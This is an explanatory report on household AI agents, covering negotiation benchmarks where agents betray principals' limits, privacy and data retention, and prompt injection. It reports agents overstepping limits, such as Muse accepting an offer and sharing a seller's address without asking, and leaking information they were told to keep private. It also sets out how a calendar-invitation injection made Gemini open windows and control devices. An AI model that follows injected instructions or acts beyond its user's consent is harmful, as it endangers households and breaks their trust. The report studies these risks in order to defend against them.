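Here v is the value of the deal, r is the principal's limit and v* is the best deal a faithful agent could have reached. Suppose someone will sell a bicycle for no less than $300, and the best attainable price is $500. If the agent sells it for $440, the surplus is (440 − 300) / (500 − 300) = 0.70. If the agent lets slip that the owner would take $300, the buyer offers $300 and the surplus is zero. That sale is still within the mandate, and the owner may be pleased with it, but the owner gets $140 less than in the first sale because the agent revealed the limit.

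Liu first checked that the test was fair by running a simple program with careful rules. The program achieved faithful success in 92% of scenarios, with an average surplus of 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the average surplus fell to zero.

Liu then tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,435 of the scenarios and kept the rest for development. Faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. These six models show the spread:

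| Model | Faithful success | Reached a deal | Revealed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (Google) | 75% | 82% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| Granite-4.2-30B (IBM) | 40% | 70% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 38% | 53% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Alibaba) | 7% | 35% | 2% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B (Nvidia) | 6% | 44% | 80% |

Models that closed more deals generally also did better on faithful success. But a deal was poor evidence that the agent had behaved well, because 48% of all agreements involved at least one breach of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. The figure for the best model was 18%.

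Nearly all the models were better at respecting the limit than at keeping it secret. The exception was the smallest Qwen model, which rarely mentioned the limit but agreed to worse terms in 26% of its negotiations. In one case, an internet company offered a customer a $140 credit. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model in the test, asked for $165 but added that the customer would complain to the authorities if she couldn't get at least $145, and the company paid $145.

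Agents also gave up too early, escalating only 56% of the time when a company refused to cooperate, although escalation was always possible. Planted instructions did the most damage of any tactic, while invented deadlines and made-up rules had almost no effect on faithful success.

Liu found that giving one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a checklist of its duties did not significantly improve its loyalty. Ordinary code that blocked unauthorized commitments prevented nearly all the unauthorized deals, but the model still revealed secrets because the code didn't inspect its messages. A provider could filter those messages. It could also withhold the real limit from the model and have separate software check each deal against that limit. The model couldn't reveal a number it never received, but it would have to bargain without knowing how much room it had.

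The scores can't be applied to the agents on sale, because Liu tested no leading closed model, such as those from Anthropic or OpenAI's GPT-6 series, and no model with more than 120 billion parameters. Some of the tested models can reason at length before answering, but Liu switched that feature off or set it low. Stronger models may well do better, although Liu found no statistically significant improvement with size within the Gemma and Qwen families.

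The counterparty is also harsher than a typical one, because real negotiators and current language models often fail to exploit the other side's limit after learning it. The checks sometimes err in the agent's favor, because they miss secrets that it paraphrases. The scenarios are synthetic and in English, and each model tried each scenario only once. The difference between closing a deal and representing someone well is the result that should apply best elsewhere, because it doesn't depend on any particular score.

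### When sellers have agents too

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language models played both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers looked for a Mexican meal or a building contractor among 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and features at the lowest price, and a purchase that lacked any of these was worth nothing to them. For example, a customer who valued a complete order at $40 and paid $18 gained $22, but lost the $18 if they wanted outdoor seating and the restaurant had none.

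When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and even worse with a longer list of results. Going from three results to 100 cut customers' total gain by about 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

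The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. This gave a fast reply an advantage of 10 to 30 times over a better offer. A provider with a conflict of interest could therefore favor a partner by letting the partner's agent answer first, without changing the rankings. These were 2025 models in an invented market, so the size of the effect may have changed.

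When agents bargain over price, a weaker model can get its user a worse deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated a buyer's agent with a budget haggling over real electronics, vehicles and homes with a seller's agent that had been told the wholesale cost. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, playing both sides. When weaker models replaced it as buyer, they paid 1% to 2% more, which would be up to $500 on a $25,000 car. When they replaced it as seller, they earned 7% to 14% less.

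Some buyer agents paid more than the list price. The seller would ask early on how much the buyer could spend, the agent would answer, and the seller would quote a price near that figure. Agents with larger budgets also bargained less, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller for the largest budgets than for the smallest. Part of that gap exists because a buyer with little money can only close a deal at a low price. Still, the gap is a reason to cap an agent's budget near the expected price instead of giving it the full account balance.

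Zhu and colleagues used models that are now old, and no real money changed hands. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a more realistic trial from December 2025. Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them in the office chat system. Each person had a $100 budget and couldn't intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees actually exchanged the goods, and one received the same model of snowboard he already owned.

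Anthropic also ran three extra versions of the market that didn't count. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, or the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when it sold the same item and paid $2.45 less when it bought. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer.

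Employees who told their agent to bargain hard weren't significantly more likely to sell, and they didn't pay significantly less when buying. They sold at higher prices, but mostly because their asking prices were higher. The choice of model mattered much more. In a commercial service, the provider makes that choice, perhaps based on which plan the user pays for.

For many users, though, the fair comparison is between using an agent and bargaining for themselves. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), a Google DeepMind study with 216 people, language models and humans achieved similar total gains in the same trading games. Many people also never haggle, and someone who would never have phoned the internet company is better off with the $145 credit a clumsy agent gets them.

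### Would users notice a worse deal?

Employees in Anthropic's trial rated deals by Opus and Haiku almost equally fair. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus as their agent in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. If each person had been equally likely to prefer either, a split at least that favorable to Opus would occur about one time in six.

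The volunteers worked for an AI company and were trading things worth about $20 with colleagues, and they may have cared more about the fun than the money. People might check a deal on a $2,000 holiday more carefully. But Anthropic showed its employees the results of all four markets, which is more than any customer gets. The woman with the $145 credit would see that she received $5 more than the company first offered, but not that it might have paid more if her agent had kept quiet.

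Satisfaction ratings and customer loyalty are weak evidence that an agent serves its users. A user can get better evidence by occasionally repeating one of the agent's shopping searches by hand, or by giving the same request to an agent from another provider. If the agent picks a hotel that costs $30 more on one occasion, that could be chance or a matter of taste. If its hotels cost more nine times out of ten and are no better, the user has good reason to ask who pays the provider.

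## What does the agent learn about a household, and who else sees it?

Even an agent that always looks for the best hotel has to know a lot about the guests. For one family trip, it may hold passport numbers, birth dates, card details, past purchases, flight times and the fact that the grandmother uses a wheelchair. If it also runs the home, it may have the door lock's log, camera footage, the thermostat schedule and the times when the children walk to school. If it can read the family's email, it also has whatever other people have written to them.

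Muse can connect to email, calendar, finance, health, fitness and smart home apps, which SiliconANGLE lists among the services it needs. Meta vice president Tarek Sheasha (*How We Built Safety Into Muse*, 2026) adds the car to this list.

### Why the combination reveals more

Suppose the family flies to Lisbon on July 3 and comes home on July 17. The airline has the dates. The lock company has a record that somebody locked the front door at 5:40 on the morning of July 3, but not of where they went. The camera company has a list of cameras, none of which covers the side gate, and a neighbor has a text message about a spare key under the blue flowerpot. An agent connected to all of these accounts can work out that the house will be empty for 14 nights, which side has no camera and how to get in.

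The agent can also infer things nobody told it, sometimes from what doesn't happen. If nobody has unlocked the door for two days and the grocery order is on hold, the family is probably away, even if the calendar doesn't mention a trip. A weekly hospital parking charge and regular appointments with "Dr. Klein" may reveal an illness.

Birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code each fit thousands of Americans, but together they often identify one person. In 2000, Latanya Sweeney estimated that the combination was enough to single out 87% of Americans, although Philippe Golle put the figure at 63% in 2006. A rough calculation shows why the share is so high. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. In a ZIP code with 10,000 residents, the chance that no one else shares a given person's combination is about (1 − 1/58,400)^9,999, or 84%.

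A burglar may now be able to get the family's travel dates, lock log and camera positions from the parent's agent account alone. Previously, the burglar would have needed access to several companies' systems.

### Where the data goes

Data collection starts when the parent connects an account. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) explains that linking Google Workspace gives the company access to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks, plus details about the files and messages. Booking a hotel in Lisbon requires perhaps two of those services. Instinct also records keystrokes, clicks and cursor positions as people use its services, and it collects precise location and audio if they allow it.

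The agent then saves notes, such as "the grandmother needs a room without steps." These notes can outlast the conversation. ChatGPT's memory summary can remain for 30 days after the user deletes the chat, according to OpenAI help pages cited in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026). Muse keeps its notes on the user's virtual machine but, according to Sheasha, sends limited data out of it to run the model (inference) and to provide technical reports on how the product is working (telemetry).

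The model that receives this data may belong to another company, possibly one the family has never heard of. Instinct's policy allows outside model providers to process Google data for Instinct, which may include the grandmother's email, but not to train on it.

People may read some of it too. OpenAI gives a limited number of authorized staff access to content and may send selected portions to service providers for safety work and annotation, in which people label examples. *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*, from Tom's Guide, covers this kind of work.

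Finally, the agent passes some facts to the hotel, which keeps the booking and the emails under its own rules. If the hotel uses its own agent to answer guests, that agent's provider may also have a copy. If the parent deletes everything held by Meta or Instinct, these records are not affected.

### What the terms allow

Meta can use what people ask Muse unless they turn this off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). By default, this includes training Meta's models, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*. Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026) reports that most large chatbots have the same default for consumers.

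| | Muse | Instinct | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | On by default, with an off switch | On by default, with an opt-out; excludes data received directly from Google Workspace | On by default for personal accounts, with an off switch |
| Where the data is | The user's virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with some data sent out | Instinct's systems and those of companies working for it | Systems of OpenAI and its service providers around the world |
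| Deletion | Users can delete message history and some other information | Users can request deletion of Google data or delete the account | Within 30 days, with exceptions |

Instinct's training opt-out applies only to future training, so Instinct may keep using models it has already trained on the user's information. Even after a user opts out, Instinct may train on anything flagged for safety review. The exclusion for Google data covers what Instinct receives "directly from Google Workspace." An email the agent reads in the connected mailbox is therefore excluded from training, but the same email may not be if the user forwards it to the agent, which is one of the usual ways to use Instinct.

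The terms of service seem to go further than the privacy policy. The AI Downside reports that the terms give Instinct a "perpetual and irrevocable" license to store, reproduce and modify users' material, including for training. A license like that leaves users in a weak position if they object later, though it doesn't mean the company will keep everything forever.

OpenAI's 30-day limit has exceptions too. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a July 2026 version of the policy that lets OpenAI keep data longer for security, safety or legal reasons. The limit also doesn't cover data that OpenAI has already separated from the account to improve its models. Users of dots can turn off memory sharing with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you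 share*).

For a household, a provider storing its conversations is probably a bigger concern than the provider training on them, though training gets most of the attention in these disputes. A model trained on millions of conversations is unlikely to reproduce one family's flight dates, but anyone who gets into the account can read a stored copy, as can the provider's staff if they have access.

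### The mailbox that stayed after the user left

In August 2026, Claire Vo disconnected the AI agent Instinct from her Google account but still received a summary of her inbox hours later. The agent told her that it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches. Another user, Peter Yang, said the agent wouldn't delete his Gmail records until the company added a deletion tool, which it did after public complaints. The AI Downside reports both accounts and adds that Instinct told the Wall Street Journal it was taking the concerns seriously.

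These accounts are good evidence that Instinct kept copies after the users withdrew access. They fit the company's policy, revised on August 26, which treats disconnecting Google and deleting the data as separate steps. Many users would reasonably expect disconnecting Google to delete the data too.

It isn't known whether Instinct kept reading new mail after Vo disconnected her account. If her summary included a message that arrived after that, it would be strong evidence that Instinct did. If every message was older, stored copies would explain the summary. Language models often describe their own systems wrongly, so the remark about plain text is weak evidence and the agent can't settle the question. An engineer at Instinct could.

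### What the hotel needs to know

The agent can't keep everything secret, because it has to share some information to book anything. A more useful standard than secrecy is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. Under this standard, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was given. A description of a flow must include the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the condition on which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "only if she agrees."

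The grandmother told her son about her hip operation so that he could help her. Nobody would object if he told her physiotherapist. If his agent tells a hotel in Lisbon, the subject and the information are the same, but the recipient has no role in her treatment and only needs to know that she can't climb stairs.

| What the hotel needs | What an over-helpful agent might send |
|---|---|
| Three adults and two children, aged 6 and 9 | Birth dates and passport scans for all five |
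| Arrival on July 3, departure on July 17 | The whole itinerary, with a note that the house will be empty |
| A room without steps and a walk-in shower | The grandmother's diagnosis and the date of her operation |
| No nuts for one guest at breakfast | The medical form from the child's school |
| A card to guarantee the booking | The most the family is willing to pay |

Nearly everything in the right-hand column relates to the trip, so a helpful agent might include it. Timing also matters. Portuguese hotels have to report foreign guests to the authorities, so this hotel will need passport details at check-in, but it doesn't need scans in its mailbox three weeks earlier.

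The same problem with timing arose in Toronto in September 2026, when Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer he didn't know was outside his house late at night. Muse had accepted an offer, given out the address and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when the buyer arrived, without telling Robb.

Sellers normally give buyers their home address for a pickup only after agreeing to the visit. Muse gave a buyer Robb's address before he had agreed. Grantham-Philips reports that Robb had put a pickup address on his Marketplace profile and had chosen "always allow" when Muse asked for access. He assumed it would still check with him before accepting an offer. A permission for "Marketplace" doesn't include a condition like "after I have agreed to a time," so the agent needs a permission that includes one.

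Contextual integrity has a weakness here because it relies on norms that people already share. There are old norms about what a secretary tells a hotel, but hardly any about what one family's agent tells another's. Couples also differ on whether they want a hotel to know it is their anniversary. A reasonable default is for the agent to share only what the task requires and let the user add details such as an anniversary.

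### How often agents disclose too much

In 2024, Yijia Shao and colleagues tested whether language models follow privacy norms when they act. In their benchmark, PrivacyLens, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when the researchers asked them whether sharing a fact would be acceptable. A model can evidently identify the norm when asked and still break it while writing an email, so quizzing an agent about privacy is a poor way to test how it will act.

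ConVerse (2025), by Amr Gomaa, Ahmed Salem and Sahar Abdelnabi, tests a situation closer to the Lisbon booking. A user's assistant talks over several turns with an outside agent that offers travel, real estate or insurance services. The outside agent works improper requests into a plausible conversation, much as a travel agency might ask about a customer's health "to suggest suitable tours." The benchmark has 12 fictional users and 864 attacks, 611 of which target private information. The score depends partly on whether the assistant gave a suitably general version of a fact, such as "a room without steps," instead of the details.

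Across seven models, the privacy attacks succeeded in up to 88% of cases, and stronger models leaked more. Perhaps a more capable assistant finds more facts that seem relevant and works harder to satisfy the other party. The 88% is the worst result against an outsider trying to extract data, so it doesn't mean that agents overshare in most ordinary bookings. But a hotel or insurer has a commercial reason to ask for more information than it needs.

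MAGPIE (2025), by Gurusha Juneja and colleagues, covers a harder situation, with 200 tasks that agents must solve together using private information, so they can't succeed by refusing to talk. Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed up to 50.7% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1%, although both had explicit instructions not to.

Liu's negotiation test also measures disclosure. Besides the user's limit, each agent received about five sensitive facts on average, such as a diagnosis or an account balance. In 47% of the situations, the user explicitly told the agent not to mention one fact that would have been tempting to use. Liu gave each fact a distinctive value so a program could search the agent's messages for it. In 28% of the situations, the agent also held documents that it could share only with the user's consent.

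Agents shared a protected document or accepted a deal without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model. These rates combine both mistakes, so the rate for documents alone must be lower. Liu notes that ConVerse and the 2026 benchmark POLAR-Bench measure what agents disclose but not what the disclosure costs in a negotiation. That omission matters less for a medical fact, because the harm from disclosing it may be unrelated to the price.

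In three of the 2024 and 2025 benchmarks, some agents revealed information they had been told to keep private. Those models are old now, and newer ones may reveal less. An instruction such as "don't share health information" is still worth adding to the agent's settings, but a family can't rely on it.

### People who never signed up

Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech pointed out to Grantham-Philips that an agent reading its user's inbox or texts also reads messages from friends and family, who never explicitly agreed to that.

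Sometimes it is unclear whether even the user agreed. Inc. columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse monitored notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his permission. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that users must first enable both a Mac security setting and a Messages connector. Aten maintains that he didn't, and the public accounts don't show who is right. On October 2, Apple announced new controls on agents' access to mail, messages and browsing history on the Mac, without naming any company.

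A partner faces a different risk, because the person most interested in their movements may be the one who runs the agent. Lock logs and camera clips have existed for years, but somebody had to search through them. With an agent, a jealous husband can ask, "When did she get home on the nights I was away?" Meta could protect the data perfectly from outsiders and still give him the answer. For someone in an abusive relationship, this may be the most serious privacy problem in the home.

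Children can't give meaningful consent to much of this, and their parents' decisions may affect them for a long time. Muse's adults-only rule applies to the account holder, not to the people in the photos. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch*, reports that Muse accessed a child's private iCloud photos during Meta's internal testing. This report is second-hand and concerns a pre-launch version, so it deserves less weight than Robb's first-hand account.

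Guests visit briefly, so a sign or a switched-off microphone may be enough for them. A babysitter or carer is there every week and depends on the family for income, so they can't easily refuse to be recorded. The family may have a good reason to put a camera at the front door or in the room of someone who often falls, but it has less reason to let an agent log when the carer sits down.

### What data protection law requires

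In the EU and the UK, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most handling of information about identifiable people. It exempts individuals acting for purely personal or household purposes, so a parent can ask an agent to plan dinner around a friend's allergy without the friend's signed consent. But in *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover a homeowner's camera that also filmed the public street. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), an English county court found that a man's doorbell and security cameras had breached his neighbor's data protection rights, partly because they could pick up conversations well beyond his property. A family that monitors a paid carer is also acting as an employer, which makes it harder to call the monitoring purely personal.

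The exemption doesn't cover the provider, since the GDPR's recitals state that the regulation still applies to companies that supply the means for household processing. Meta or Instinct therefore needs a legal basis for handling the babysitter's messages. Its contract with the parent doesn't provide one, because the babysitter isn't a party to it. The company would probably rely on its "legitimate interests," which it has to weigh against hers, with particular care if the person is a child. Legitimate interests aren't enough for information about health or religion, which generally requires explicit consent or one of a short list of other grounds. This rule is awkward for a product that reads whole mailboxes, because people often mention their illnesses in email.

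The company must also collect no more data than its purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary. In principle, it has to inform people whose data it got from somebody else, unless that would take disproportionate effort. The babysitter can ask the company to give her a copy of her data or delete it, but the company may have no practical way to find her data in millions of other people's mailboxes.

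The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on AI agents in January 2026. It warned that personal assistants concentrate a lot of information in one place, and that companies may define an agent's purpose so broadly that almost any data would seem necessary. "Help with daily life" is one such purpose. If the purpose were more specific, such as "book this trip," the family and the regulator could check whether the data was necessary for it.

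The ICO and three other British regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper and not a statement of policy, gives the example of an agent that manages an inbox and accidentally shares confidential emails or login details. It also mentions that ICO rules require traceable logs and meaningful human involvement. Detailed logging conflicts with data minimization, because a complete log of everything the agent read is a second copy of the mailbox. An entry such as "sent room requirements to the hotel, July 1" would usually be enough to trace a mistake without repeating the contents.

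The United States has no general federal privacy law, though many states have their own. Federal law does require online services to get parental consent before knowingly collecting personal data from a child under 13. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for too long and undermined parents' deletion requests.

### Which remedies help

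Processing data on a device in the home keeps it away from the provider and is the strongest protection against leaks from the cloud. But the best models need far more computing power than a smart speaker has, and the market has recently moved toward the cloud. In March 2025, as Amazon prepared Alexa Plus, it removed a setting that had let owners of some Echo speakers keep their voice recordings off its servers. Local processing also doesn't prevent oversharing, because an agent that runs entirely in the home can still email a grandmother's diagnosis to someone who doesn't need it.

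As a compromise, Meta plans a confidential version of Muse that would run in its cloud but prevent Meta from seeing inside the user's machine. Axios reported in September that the company hoped to release it by the end of 2026. It would protect users from curious staff and some kinds of break-in if outside experts can verify the design, but a husband who owns the account could still see what the agent learns about his wife.

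An agent can limit what a hotel learns by sharing only the facts the booking requires. Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues tested a design for this, called AirGapAgent, in 2024. One model sees the user's full profile and the task, and selects the facts the task requires. A second model talks to the outsider and receives only those facts. When an outsider tried to trick an ordinary agent built on Gemini Ultra into treating private facts as relevant, the share of data the agent protected fell from 94% to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97% because the model talking to the outsider didn't have the rest of the data.

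The first model can still choose badly, and the hotel may ask a legitimate question that nobody anticipated. The agent then has to check with the user, which takes a minute. That delay seems acceptable when the alternative is to trust the agent's discretion with the whole mailbox.

Separate memories are the best answer to the empty-house problem. The travel agent needs passports and dates, but not the lock log. The home agent needs instructions to water the plants and run the lights in the evening until July 17, but not the flight number or the hotel. The family loses some convenience, since neither agent can turn up the heating when the flight home lands early unless somebody connects the two. Separate memories for each adult would also help partners, as long as the person who pays for the account can't open them all. None of this works if the provider combines the data in its own systems,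 so the separation has to apply there as well as in the app.

Deletion is the weakest of these remedies because it comes last. By the time a user deletes their data, the hotel has the email, the provider may have trained a model on the data, and a summary may remain for another month. Deletion would work better if it were automatic. A provider could delete the passport scans when the family gets home and the lock log after a week, and keep only what somebody has asked it to remember. For a user who is leaving a service now, the safest order is to delete the stored data, disconnect the accounts, and then ask the agent about an old email to check whether the agent still has it.

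## Whose instructions will the agent follow?

An outsider can manipulate a family's agent by leaving an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a hotel listing or an email. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The term covers text, speech or images from someone other than the principal that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

### Commands and content in one stream

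A language model takes in all its text as one stream. The provider's rules usually come first, then the user's request, then whatever the agent's tools have fetched, such as emails and web pages. The software puts markers between these parts, and providers train their models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But the model generates its next words from the whole stream, and nothing in the stream reliably stops it from treating a sentence in an email as a command.

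Older software has a barrier between instructions and data. If someone types a command to delete all records into the "name" box of a booking form, a well-built database stores the command as text and doesn't run it.

An agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds, because errands depend on them. If a store's refund page says to put the order number in the email's subject line, the agent should do so. The agent has to judge whether an instruction belongs to the job its user gave it, and attackers try to make their instructions look as if they do. A hotel listing might include a note to AI agents claiming that the guest has already agreed to a more expensive room. An email might be disguised as a security notice from the agent's provider. A calendar entry might contain a command where the meeting's name should be. The user may never see this text, which can be tiny or the same color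 as the background.

Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarizes them. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user. Muse, Instinct and OpenAI's dots all do both.

### The calendar invitations of 2025

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that an injection could reach the devices in a home. They attacked Google's Gemini assistant, using only their own accounts and one of their own apartments. The attack went roughly like this:

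1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. This requires only the victim's email address.
2. The victim later asks Gemini what is on the calendar.
3. Gemini fetches the events, and the title enters the stream along with the real appointments.
4. Gemini follows the instruction and uses its connection to Google Home.

The researchers used this method to open the apartment's windows, turn on the boiler and control the lights. In other versions, the instruction told Gemini to wait until the user typed "thanks" and then open a website that revealed the phone's location or start a Zoom call that showed the user on video. The delay makes the cause harder to spot, because the user sees an ordinary list of meetings first.

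The team demonstrated 14 attacks and rated ten of them high risk or worse. These are the team's own ratings, but the videos are strong evidence that the attacks worked on a product people were using.

The researchers reported the techniques to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. In a statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical," although the researchers had filmed them.

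The fixes didn't permanently stop attacks through calendar invitations. PointGuard AI's *Gemini Prompt Injection Exposes Calendar Data* reports that in January 2026 the security firm Miggo disclosed another one, which made Gemini write summaries of private meetings into new calendar entries that the attacker could read. PointGuard sells security products, so it has a reason to stress such flaws, but Google doesn't claim to have eliminated them either. Writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem a company solves and then moves on from.

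### How often attacks succeed now

The lowest published attack success rates are for Anthropic's models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a test of Claude Fable 5.1 by the security firm Gray Swan. The test used 1,804 attacks that people had devised in public competitions and that had worked against several models. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try and 1.0% of the time with 15 tries. Within 15 tries, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

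Even 0.1% isn't negligible for an attack that is so easy to repeat. If the rate held for an email that a million agents read, about 1,000 would obey it. Fable 5.1 did worse, at 4.1% within 15 tries, when it operated a computer by clicking and typing on the screen, as household agents often do.

Scores like these can go out of date quickly. When Claude Opus 5 launched, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 tries. Anthropic's September report gave a rate of 4.8% for the same model, after adding 670 attacks and nine scenarios. The Decoder also reported that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. That is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 2%. It could be higher in practice because attackers keep using whatever works.

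In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Several of them work at Perplexity, whose deployed browser agent had come across thousands of pages with injections in the year to September 2026. The researchers kept the wording of those injections, rewrote the pages around them to protect privacy, and gave seven agents 1,024 tasks. If an injection failed, other language models studied what the agent had done and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table shows how often the injections succeeded against five of the agents.

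| Model behind the agent | Injection as found | After rewriting | After rewriting, where the attack required an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 93% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 91% |

The last column matters most to a household because it covers attacks that make the agent take an action, such as sending a message. The other attacks only had to change the agent's answer, though a false answer about which hotel is best can also cost the household money.

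Which column is realistic depends on the attacker. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually can't practice, because they don't know how the target is set up and repeated attempts get noticed. This argument is good for a company's internal system but weaker for a consumer product like Muse, because anyone can sign up, practice on their own account, and send the email that worked to other people.

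Choosing a newer or larger model doesn't reliably protect against attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, and they succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). Anthropic had a similar result on coding tasks, where an automated attacker got 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in seven against the smaller Sonnet 5.

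Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan test built from 85 recorded tasks by coding and personal agents, and warns that the automated attacker had trained against Claude models. Such an attacker may do unusually well or badly against another company's models.

### What each defense guarantees

Providers can train a model on examples of injections so that it ignores them. Gavish reports that this has made attacks on Gemini less successful without making it less efficient at routine work, but gives no figures. Training barely reduces an agent's usefulness, but it can't guarantee that the agent will ignore every injection, because the model still reads injected instructions and may follow one that differs from its training examples.

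Filters check outside material before the agent acts on it. In Anthropic's coding test, filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 9.3% to 2.1%, though the attacker still got through at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. Filters also flag harmless material. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as a filter, it flagged about 14% of harmless pages, so an agent comparing 40 hotels would lose five or six of them. Their own small filter flagged only 1.35% of harmless HTML pages and cost $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, compared with $19 or more for the leading models.

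Even a 1.35% false alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If one page in 1,000 contains an injection, the filter would raise 13 or 14 false alarms for every real one. Ordinary pages may cause fewer false alarms than the harmless pages in the test, which were copies of attacked pages with the injection removed.

Having the agent's own model look out for injections may not be enough, though it might seem simpler. In 74% of the cases where a model in this study followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in a separate test. As with privacy norms, recognizing an attack when asked about it is evidently a different skill from resisting it during a task.

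A stronger approach keeps trusted and untrusted text apart. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL, in which one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages and extracts details such as a date or a price. Ordinary software runs the plan and tracks where each detail came from, so it can stop the agent from sending the family's address to a recipient whose name came from a stranger's email.

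Under this design, a web page can't add a step to the plan, however persuasive its wording, though it can still show a false price. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. It has particular trouble with requests like "do whatever the landlord's email asks," because they require outside text to determine the plan.

Narrow permissions give the simplest guarantee. An agent that has no connection to the front door can't unlock it, whatever it reads. Home Assistant, a popular open-source program for running a smart home, limits its built-in AI interface to devices the owner has chosen to expose, and leaves out all administrative tasks. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, decided not to use that interface because it was too limited for their agents, which had to repair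 failed automations and respond to power cuts. Broader permissions make an agent more useful when something breaks, but they also increase the harm it can do if somebody misleads it.

A confirmation request only gives a person a chance to refuse, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. The request also has to come from ordinary software rather than the model. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), language models controlled robot arms, and instructions planted in emails and vendor updates succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases. None of the models requested confirmation first. The test was probably small, since those percentages match nine and ten successes out of 11, but a household clearly can't rely on the model to request confirmation when it is needed. The same software should also write the approval screen's text, because a misled model could describe "open the windows" as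 "air quality check."

Nassi and colleagues suggest, as a last resort, a countdown with a cancel button before the agent acts. This is a poor safeguard against opening a window at three in the morning, because the action goes ahead if everyone is asleep.

Nassi and colleagues estimated that several defenses together would lower the risk of an attacker opening the windows from critical to medium. They assumed that the attacker would then need advanced expertise, a cluster of powerful computers and months of preparation. That assumption looks optimistic now that language models can rewrite a failed attack by themselves, although the agents in Chen's test didn't have the protections Nassi's team proposed.

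Training and filters are probably enough for tasks that only involve reading, such as summarizing the news. But if the agent can operate locks or windows, make payments or message strangers, the household needs at least one barrier that works even when the model has been fooled.

### Television, small talk and a yoga pose

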